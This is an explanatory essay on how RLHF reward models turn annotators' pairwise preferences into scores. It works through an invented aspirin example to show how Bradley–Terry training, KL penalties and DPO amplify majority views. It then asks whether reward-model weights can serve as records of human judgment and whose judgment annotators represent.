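# Reward models as records of human judgment: versions, audits and governance

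## How human judgments become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for responses that people are likely to prefer. Chatbot developers train it on people's comparisons of machine-written answers, then use its scores to train the policy, the language model that will answer users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one of several stages of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

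Developers train a second network, the reward model, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. People also cannot judge every output the policy produces during training, so the reward model scores the outputs in their place. Anyone who wants to know whose judgment a chatbot follows, or to correct that judgment, therefore has to start with how human judgments got into the reward model.

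### From a guideline to a label

The developer, usually with a data vendor, first draws up an annotation guideline, the written instructions for the annotators who will judge the outputs. Lambert describes these guidelines as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and points to OpenAI's for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, as a popular public example. The annotation guideline is often based on a domain standard, a rule or professional consensus that the judgment is meant to apply, such as a clinical guideline.

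An annotator sees a prompt with two responses, ideally from the same family of models that the developer is training, and picks one. Many interfaces ask for a degree of preference on a scale of five or eight steps, though developers commonly reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The chosen response is only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches. A small contract, worth about $500,000 in Lambert's example, runs for about six weeks, and the developer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

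An invented example makes the steps concrete. A company is building a health-information assistant, and one of its prompts comes from a healthy 65-year-old who asks whether to start taking aspirin every day. Answer A is that a low daily dose can be worth starting at that age, depending on the risks of heart disease and of bleeding, and that a doctor can help to decide. Answer B is that a healthy person of 65 should not start, because the risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit. The guideline tells annotators to prefer the answer that better fits current clinical advice and, if both fit, the clearer one. Ten annotators judge the pair. Seven prefer A and three prefer B. (The answers and all the numbers are invented, and the arithmetic below comes out the same whichever answer is medically right.)

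When ten preference labels split seven to three in favor of A over B, the company can keep all ten or take a majority vote and store a single label, "A beats B". The two options lead to different reward models.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard reward model rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of the two strengths added together. If r stands for the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

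P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

To build a network that produces such scores, the developer takes a pretrained language model, the base model, and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. For every labelled pair the training procedure computes a loss, which the RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's textbook, gives as

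loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the chosen response's score falls below the other's. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

The total loss over all ten labels for the aspirin pair is −7 ln sigmoid(gap) − 3 ln sigmoid(−gap), where the gap is r(A) − r(B). The loss is lowest when sigmoid(gap) equals 0.7, so the fitted gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85. The data determine only this difference. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit exactly as well as scores of 100.85 and 100, so a single score by itself does not show how good an answer is.

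Now take the majority vote instead. One label remains, and its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is the best one. In practice other things hold the gap down: the same weights have to fit a great many other pairs, and developers commonly run through the data only once to avoid overfitting. But nothing in the label itself says 70%. (For the same reason a real network trained on all ten labels would land near 0.85 at best, since the other pairs pull on it too.)

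The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests, suits reward modeling less obviously than its popularity suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the model was originally used to match players in games of chance and skill, whereas preference data contains comparisons of only a few pairs of responses. A chess player's rating rests on many games, but a response to a health question may appear in only one comparison, in which case its score depends on what the network has learned from other prompts. Ten judgments on one pair, as in the aspirin example, would be unusual.

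Developers have tried training reward models on more than which response the rater preferred. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the training loss, so that a strong preference required a larger gap between the two responses' scores than a weak one. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it at larger scale, and the RLHF Book reports that no such modification has become standard practice.

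### What optimisation does with the gap

The policy now generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of two responses that split annotators 51 to 49. Even a reward model that captures this split perfectly scores the first response slightly higher, and a policy that maximises the score with no other restraint will produce that response every time.

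Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of the policy as it was before this stage. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β (beta) sets the price of moving. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from B to A can bring no further gain. That condition gives

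odds of A over B in the policy = odds in the reference × e^(gap/β).

In the aspirin example the gap is ln(7/3), so the multiplier is 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the result for a reference model that produces A and B equally often, and for one that produces A one time in ten.

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
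| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

*Invented example: seven of ten annotators prefer A. The shares count only responses A and B.*

The policy reproduces the annotators' 70% in only one cell, where β = 1 and the reference model favours neither A nor B. At β = 0.5, a reference model that leans towards B still outweighs the annotators' preference. At β = 0.1, the reference model hardly matters, and nearly every user gets the majority's view.

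Developers work at the low end of the table. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and calculate that at 0.1 the policy produces an output preferred 80% of the time 99.9999% of the time. They suggest splitting the penalty in two, so that a developer can set the variety of the outputs separately from how closely the policy follows the reference model. Xiao and colleagues suggest a different penalty that makes the policy's probabilities match the reward model's at the optimum. A practical version tested on Llama-2-7B reduced the remaining mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 on their measure, which is an improvement but still far from a match.

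It is harder to say how much of this happens in deployed systems. The formula describes an optimum, and training may stop well short of it; Xiao and colleagues read OpenAI's public statements as pointing to early stopping. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the reference model and the choice of human target, so the formula alone is not enough to determine it. However, Xiao and colleagues also cite earlier measurements by Santurkar and others, in which language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. That fits the arithmetic but does not prove that β was the cause.

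Sharpening is not always a fault. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Where disagreement is random error, exaggerating the majority preference corrects mistakes, much as a majority vote would. A result of 99.98% for A is what the company wants if the three annotators who preferred answer B had misread the guideline, but it is a bad result if they were the only three who had treated patients for bleeding. The gap of 0.85 would be the same in both cases.

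A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy on it, by having the policy write several answers and showing the user only the one with the highest score. The size of the gap between two scores then doesn't matter, because an answer that leads by just 0.01 will always be chosen over the other.

### Other ways of storing a judgment

In AI feedback, a language model compares the two responses instead of a person. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained a reward model on human labels for helpfulness and machine labels for harmlessness. The main motive is to reduce cost. Human judgment affects the machine labels indirectly, through the instructions given to the labelling model and whatever that model learned during training.

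A reward model can also be generative, meaning that it writes an assessment before giving a verdict or a score. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model given a prompt to compare two answers, much as an annotator is given a guideline. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes scalar models, which return only a number, as opaque and prone to reward surface features, while generative models give readable reasons but vary more from run to run. Written reasons are easier to dispute than a number, but they may not be what produced the verdict.

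A rubric puts part of the judgment in a written list of criteria, outside the network, and a judge model checks a response against each one. For the aspirin question, a rubric might contain "mentions the risk of bleeding" and "asks about existing heart disease". Experts wrote the early rubrics by hand, which *CDRRM* (2026) calls fundamentally unscalable, and much recent work has language models write them. *Rubricon* (2026) tests this on health questions by training a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 prompts from the HealthBench dataset, with machine-written rubrics as the source of reward, and grading it on 500 other prompts with expert-written rubrics. Its machine-written rubrics beat those of the strongest rival method at every checkpoint.

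Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it amounts to reading the equation for the optimum backwards. If the best policy is the reference model's probabilities reweighted by e^(reward/β), then any policy implies a reward:

r(response) = β × ln(policy probability / reference probability), up to a constant for each prompt.

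The developer puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference labels. With the ten aspirin labels, the implied gap is again 0.85, and the odds shift by the same multiplier as before. But there is no separate reward network to store, test or give to an outsider. Computing the reward requires the policy, the exact reference model and β, so a company that deletes the reference model after training can no longer compute it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the implied reward is undefined where the reference model gives a response zero probability, and poorly calibrated where the probability is very low. Zhong and colleagues report that implicit rewards are generally worse than explicit ones for judging responses.

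### What developers use now, and what they publish

Developers have not settled on one form of reward. For mathematics and code, they increasingly avoid learned judgments because a program can check the answer. They still use reward models where a program can't, as with most advice to a 65-year-old.

The plain Bradley–Terry model was still competitive in 2025. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight scalar models using only the standard loss. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o as a judge. The benchmarks measure agreement with preference labels and known correct answers. Stronger judges than GPT-4o have appeared since.

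Two large open models of 2026 used other methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer and outputs a confidence level, which the developers convert into a Bradley–Terry win rate. For research reports, they use a judge with a rubric. The judge can return "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "unsatisfied", but the developers collapsed the scale to two values after finding that "partially satisfied" verdicts often differed from experts' judgments. Their penalty coefficient in the final stage is 0.001, on a reward between 0 and 1. If the penalty applied to whole responses exactly as in the formula above, a difference of one percentage point in win rate would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

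*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the developers wrote rubric-guided training data and used the policy itself as the generative reward model, training it to judge and to answer at the same time. They report that this needed only a minimal set of human annotations. As with DPO, training leaves no separate reward model. Here the judge also changes during training, because it is the model being trained.

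Much less is known about the leading closed models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and machine preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers from releasing annotators' work. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest human datasets recently released for models.

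Much larger public collections exist, but people labelled only a small part of them. Liu and colleagues pooled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They sent every pair that humans had originally labelled to the first stage, which yielded roughly one million pairs. Even in that stage, language models supplied the training labels, and human-verified pairs served mainly to check the result and guide the labelling models. The annotators could consult search engines and AI assistants as long as they made the final judgment themselves, and the developers count the resulting labels as human annotation. The second stage handled the tens of millions of remaining pairs without human annotators.

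## Is a reward model a record of the judgments it was trained on?

When training ends, the company in the aspirin example has a file of preference labels and a reward model, both of which seem to preserve what its annotators thought. Vendors' contracts often require the labels to stay private, and a company may not keep them at all. It would be convenient if the reward model could replace the file, but whether it can depends on what counts as a record. Records managers already have a detailed definition.

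### What makes something a record

The usual definition of a record comes from the international standard for records management, ISO 15489-1. *Information and documentation* (2016) defines a record as information that a person or organisation creates, receives and keeps as evidence and as an asset, to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. "Evidence" here means documentation of a transaction, which can be as small as one exchange between two people or systems. An annotator's choice between two answers about aspirin qualifies.

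The definition doesn't rule out a neural network, since ISO lets an organisation manage any set of information as a record, whatever its form. But a record needs four properties before anyone can rely on it as evidence. *What is a record?*, a guide from the Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for digital archiving, explains them. A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and the stated person made it at the stated time. It is reliable if it gives a full and accurate account of the facts. It has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, with any authorised addition marked and traceable. It is usable if people can find, retrieve and read it in good time, along with the records it relates to.

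ISO also treats metadata, the data about a record's context and structure, as an essential part of the record. It recommends that someone with direct knowledge of the event, or the system that routinely handles such events, create the record at the time or soon afterwards. A row in the company's file that reads "annotator 6 preferred B to A on 3 March, under guideline 2.1" (an invented example) can meet all of this. A row that reads only "A beats B" meets much less of it, because it omits who judged, when, and by what rule.

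Records differ from summaries and predictors. A summary, such as "seven of ten annotators preferred A", is drawn from records and deliberately omits detail. A reader can check it against the records but can't reconstruct them from it. A predictor estimates something nobody has observed, such as which answer an eleventh annotator would pick, and people value it for being right. A weather station's log, its monthly average and its forecast for tomorrow differ in the same way. To find out whether it rained last Tuesday, people would check the log rather than a forecast, however good the forecast was.

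### The case for calling it a record

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe reward models as "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". An encoding is not yet a record, and their own results give reasons for doubt. But someone who wanted to get from the one to the other could argue as follows:

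1. The model is a product of the annotators' judgments.
2. It returns those judgments when someone asks for them.
3. Where it goes beyond them, it gives the answer the annotators would have given.

Each of these claims is partly true. Training fits the model to the labels, a well-fitted model scores the preferred answer higher, and developers use reward models because they can score new answers. If the claims were entirely true, an auditor with the weights would hardly need the labels.

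### What the base model contributes

A reward model is shaped both by its labels and by the vast amount of text its base model had already learned from. Calling it a product of the judgments would require knowing how much of what the base model learned remains after training on the labels.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues devised a method called exhaustive token search. They give a reward model a prompt that invites a very short answer, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the response. A token is a unit of text the model processes, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a scrap of computer code. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000. Sorting the tokens by score gives the model's highest- and lowest-rated one-token answers, without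 anyone having to guess beforehand which answers might be interesting. The method is hard to extend to longer answers, because Gemma's vocabulary allows more than 65 billion two-token answers.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma ranked versions of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest.

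Their 2026 study covers ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 variants of the question instead of one, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and had the models score words from lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One pair of lists separates agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "freedom"), from communion, meaning relationships with other people ("love", "friends"). They compared ranks because raw scores sit on a different scale in each model. On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

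The top of the ranking matters most because a policy learns to give the highest-scoring answers. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in their top ten, so they also favoured communion, but less exclusively.

The results for lists of moral terms were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the order stayed the same when the question was about the worst thing instead of the best. This looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than a difference in values.

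Christian and colleagues then looked for the same differences in the base models themselves. In both the raw pretrained versions and the versions tuned to follow instructions, Llama gave agency words a higher rank by probability than Gemma did, and Gemma did the same for communion words. They also borrowed the idea behind direct preference optimisation, that any two language models imply a reward. If Llama were what Gemma became after training on some reward, what would that reward favour? The plain log ratio of the two models' probabilities gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it:

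implicit score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p),

where p is a token's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. They checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and it recovered all ten. When they applied it to the original models, "Freedom" came first out of about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

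The finished reward models also vary in size, developer and training method, so these comparisons alone don't show that the base model causes the differences between them. The 2026 paper reports that the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how the original ten models' rankings differed. In the 2025 analysis, however, most of that effect disappeared once Christian, Kirk and colleagues included each model's place on RewardBench, the leaderboard from which they had taken the models. In the best-fitting version, leaderboard rank had a coefficient of 0.69 and the base model had one of 0.05. The "love" and "freedom" models were both trained with a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may exaggerate the contrast.

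Controlled training provides better evidence. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data, settings and standard Bradley–Terry loss. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the Gemma-based model gradually raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised them for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing before it closed.

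In runs on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, the gap shrank as the dataset grew, and it made little difference which of two datasets the pairs came from. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, but that figure does not apply to other base models. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its preference did not weaken during training, and it still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Models trained elsewhere with the text-preserving method showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although the method may be responsible for that.

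The labels shape a reward model, but so does the text used to train its base model, which was written by people other than the annotators. Two reward models trained on the same labels can therefore disagree if their base models were trained on different text.

Readers can tell a ledger's ink from its entries, but they can't separate the base model's influence on a score from the annotators' judgments. This weakens the defence that every medium adds something to what it records. A stronger defence is that annotators mostly compare full answers to practical requests, and probably very few of the training pairs had anything to do with the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues observe that models built on different bases perform similarly on RewardBench, which suggests that the base model matters less for cases close to those people judged. The company could therefore use either base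 model and get much the same gap between its two aspirin answers, but get different scores on a question that none of its annotators saw.

### Three histories behind one score

Suppose the base model contributed nothing and the fit was perfect. The reward model's scores for the aspirin pair would differ by 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance that a person prefers A. Here are three ways 100 annotators could have produced that gap. All the numbers are invented.

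| What happened | What the same people would do if asked again | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B | The same 70 would pick A | Find out why the 30 disagree |
| Every person is unsure and picks A 70% of the time | About 70 would pick A, but not the same 70 | Write a clearer guideline or collect more labels |
| 50 people judged under an old rule, and 45 picked A; 50 judged under a new rule, and 25 picked A | Under the new rule, they would split evenly | Set the old labels aside |

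In every case the training procedure receives 70 rows in which A wins and 30 in which B wins. If the company presents the rows in the same order and starts from the same weights, the trained weights will be identical, so no one could tell the histories apart by inspecting them.

The history with two rules is the worst for anyone who hopes to use the model as a record. Labels from the old rule alone would give a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, and labels from the new rule alone would give zero. The model's gap of 0.85 matches neither and corresponds to a view that no group of annotators held.

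In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a preference label but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include the annotator's identity, random error in a person's choices, the date of the comparison, and the objective the annotator was following. They argue that preference learning nearly always involves some hidden context, and they prove that the standard method then ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

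A reward model's scores can reverse the majority preference even for pairs that people did judge. Suppose ten annotators (again invented) rank three answers, X, Y and Z. Six rank Y first, then X, then Z. The other four rank X first, then Z, then Y. Six of the ten therefore prefer Y to X. But X beats Z every time and Y beats Z only six times in ten, so X has an average win rate of 70% and Y one of 60%. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores put X ahead of Y by about 0.31. That difference implies that 58% of the annotators preferred X to Y, when only 40% did.

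A reward model also doesn't record how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income American students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 point from seeing something else, and the other 20% gain 10 points from the grant information. The grant information is worth an average of 2 points per user, and the alternative 0.8. But the labels favour the alternative by 80 to 20, so the reward model favours it too.

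As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that output a spread of possible scores instead of a single score. On a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for avoiding harm, the spread helped reveal where the two aims conflicted. A developer could use it to find responses that deserve a second look. The spread would not distinguish the three aspirin histories, because the training data would be the same 100 rows in each.

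At best, then, the model returns a summary of the judgments that leaves out how many people made them. A reward gap of 0.85 fits a preference of seven people out of ten and one of 7,000 out of 10,000 equally well.

### Models of judges

The claim that the model gives the answer the annotators would have given is about prediction, and psychologists were testing a very similar claim long before reward models existed. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), credits Hammond in 1955 and Hoffman in 1960 with pointing out that a simple formula can predict an expert's judgments accurately. Henry Wallace had suggested in 1923 that such formulas could show what was on a corn judge's mind. The expert judges a set of cases, each described by a few numbers, and the researcher finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best matches the judgments. Hoffman called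 the result "paramorphic", meaning that it simulates the judgments without any claim that the expert's mind works by weighted sums.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked what would happen if a formula replaced the expert. He used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged from the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg built a formula for each psychologist from that person's ratings alone, then compared the formula and the psychologist with the true diagnoses. He found that 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When he built the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time.

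The formula wins because people are inconsistent. Boredom, fatigue and distraction change their judgments from one day to the next, and random changes can only make them less accurate. Goldberg makes this exact with an equation that Hammond and his colleagues had developed:

accuracy of the judge = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

accuracy of the formula = G × R_e

Every term here is a correlation. R_e measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis. G measures how closely the judge's weighting agrees with the best one, and R_s measures how well the judge's weighting predicts the judge's ratings. C captures any skill that the weighted sum misses, such as noticing an informative combination of scores.

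For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. These values give the formula an accuracy of 0.31 and the judge an accuracy of 0.29, of which 0.24 comes from the weighted sum and about 0.05 from other skill. (Goldberg's own average for the judges is 0.28, because multiplying averages doesn't give exactly the average of the products.) The formula is more accurate because its consistency adds more than the judge's other skill does.

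The formula would make a bad record of the psychologist's ratings because, with R_s at 0.77, it misses about two-fifths of their variation. Suppose a psychologist rated a patient as neurotic, the formula gives psychotic, and the patient was psychotic. The formula's diagnosis is better, but it is a false record of what the psychologist wrote down. The same smoothing that improves the diagnosis causes this error.

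Much depends on whether "would have given" refers to an annotator's answer late on a Friday, their average answer over many attempts, or their answer after an hour with the medical literature. Training on labels pushes the model towards something like the average. An annotator who had misread the aspirin question might be glad to be overruled, but someone investigating the labelling would want to know about the misreading.

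Consistency doesn't correct errors that everyone shares. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if all the judges hold the same misconception about some piece of information, the model will reproduce it. Modelling also adds nothing once enough people's ratings have been averaged, because averaging has already removed most of the inconsistency. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists had an accuracy of 0.35, and a formula fitted to that mean reached only 0.33.

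Dawes raises the more awkward possibility that the formulas did well without capturing anything particular to the judges. To test this, he and his colleague Corrigan kept the direction of each factor's effect (higher test scores still counted in an applicant's favour, for instance) but chose the sizes of the weights at random, ten thousand times for each task. They also tried weighting every factor equally.

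| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Assigned values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

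*Average correlation with the correct answer, as reported by Dawes.*

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every task. Dawes concludes that experts contribute mainly by knowing which factors to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. A reward model's high score on a benchmark with known answers is therefore poor evidence that it has captured how its annotators weighed different factors.

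The analogy has limits. Goldberg's formulas had 11 weights and reward models have billions, so a reward model can capture far more of how people judge, including combinations that no weighted sum could express. A diagnosis can also be checked against a correct answer. When annotators choose the funnier of two jokes, there is no such answer, so the model can't be more correct than they are. Even in the older studies, the formulas' advantage could depend on how the inputs were scaled. Dawes mentions a study by Libby in which 77% of bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies better than their formulas did. Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and found that 72% of the formulas then beat the officers.

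Some of a reward model's departures from its judges do not come from removing noise. The token search by Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that a Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and "homosexuals" second from the bottom among about 128,000 possible answers to the "greatest thing ever" question. It is hard to believe that the annotators meant this. The researchers think it likely that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that annotators reject. If so, annotators rejected abusive answers and the model extended the penalty to words for the people being abused. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not trace the effect to particular labels. They also found that more common words tended to score higher, in some models even after controlling for how positive the words were, and they suspect that this effect comes from the base model.

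The same researchers compared the ten models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or ideas they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices about 7,530 items. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.29 between the models and the website's visitors, and 0.55 among the models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. The visitors were not the annotators, so the low agreement doesn't prove that the models misrepresent anyone. But the models' disagreement with one another is a reason not to treat any one of them as the authority on what people would have preferred.

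### Keeping the labels with the model

A good reply to these objections is that the weights don't have to be the whole record. ISO counts content and metadata together as the record, and it allows records to form aggregations that document a whole process. A company could manage the labels, the annotation guideline and the reward model together as one record. The objections about the base model and the three histories would then be much weaker, because an investigator could look up the judgments instead of inferring them from a score.

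Within the bundle, though, the labels are the part that records what people judged. The company could not recover lost labels from the weights, but if it lost the weights and kept the rest, it would still know that seven of ten annotators preferred A, and it could train another model.

The weights are instead evidence of what the company made of the judgments, and hence of what the policy was rewarded for. A saved copy can be an excellent record of this, because the system that did the training produced it at the time and anyone can check that it hasn't changed since. Suppose the chatbot tells a 65-year-old to start taking aspirin and she complains. The labels can show whether the annotators preferred that advice, but only the weights can show whether the reward model scored it highly. The two may differ, because the base model and thousands of other pairs also affect the score.

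The reply works only if the labels are themselves good records. If the bundle had a hundred rows of "A beats B", with no names, dates or guideline versions, the three aspirin histories would be as hard to tell apart using the bundle as they are using the weights.

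## Whose judgment is recorded

One row in the aspirin company's file shows that annotator 6 preferred B, the answer advising a healthy 65-year-old not to start aspirin. It does not record whether annotator 6 was guessing what the company wanted, giving a medical opinion, or casting something like a vote. The difference matters once the company's medical lead reads the row and disagrees with the choice.

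In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers use annotators in three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Developers usually don't state or defend which role they are using, he says.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, annotators judge answers on behalf of the designers, who have views about good answers but no time to judge thousands of pairs. So an annotator who picks an answer the designers would have rejected has made a mistake.

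In the evidence role, annotators know something that the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's view, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Designers who disagree with the labels then have a reason to change their minds.

In the authority role, annotators have some right to decide. Their labels count because of who they are, and the designers have a reason to act on those labels even when they believe the labels are mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". He finds it implausible that a single crowdworker has this authority. The group has to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company probably has to consent to its authority, which companies rarely do explicitly.

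Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels.

| Role | Who should judge | A suitable question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers, or with each other | A single winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, which answer is correct? | Compare them with each other | A single winner is usually enough |
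| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Which answer would most people find acceptable? | Use neither comparison | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant be allowed to give this answer? | Use neither comparison | Decide what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

*After Coyne, with his sample questions adapted to the aspirin case.*

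Agreement between annotators is a sensible check when there is one right answer, because annotators who judge well should agree. Annotators who represent a divided population should disagree about as often as the population does. Removing the dissenters would raise agreement but make the labels a less accurate record of the population's views.

### Who may overrule a label

Coyne writes about how to design the labelling, and most of what follows about stored labels is inferred from his scheme. Suppose the medical lead would have picked A where annotator 6 picked B.

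If annotator 6 was extending the company's judgment, the lead can overrule the label at will, as Coyne himself concludes. On this view, an error is any departure from what the designers would have chosen.

If the label is evidence about medicine, the lead needs better evidence to overrule it, such as a clinical guideline that annotator 6 overlooked. Seniority isn't enough, and the lead may be wrong. If the label is evidence about what the public thinks, the lead can't refute it even by proving that most people prefer A, because a good sample includes people who don't. In that case, the errors to look for are a skewed sample and a row that misreports annotator 6's view.

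If annotator 6 sits on a representative panel with authority over the question, the lead can't overrule the label merely because it is wrong. The valid complaints are mostly about procedure, for example that the company chose the panel improperly. But Coyne allows some limits on content, such as requiring that a ruling about what is harmful be a reasonable view of harm.

Whatever the role, a row that lists B as annotator 6's choice is a false record if annotator 6 clicked A. If annotator 6 did choose B, a company that overrules the label for training should add its own judgment beside the original instead of rewriting the row, because the original is accurate.

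### How developers have used annotators

Coyne reads the early OpenAI papers as extension. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues gave their vendor written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. They warned that a model can fit the annotators' judgments without capturing what the researchers care about. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with them on about 73% of comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but leaving out the annotators who agreed least did not improve the reward model.

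For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, and Coyne reports a "soft" cut-off at 75%. He also quotes Ouyang and colleagues' paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes aligning the model to "our preferences". In the full passage, Ouyang and colleagues list the annotators' preferences before their own, add those of the customers who supplied the prompts, and say they are not claiming that these are the right people to ask. Their 40 or so contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so the data don't show whether another contractor would have disagreed on those comparisons.

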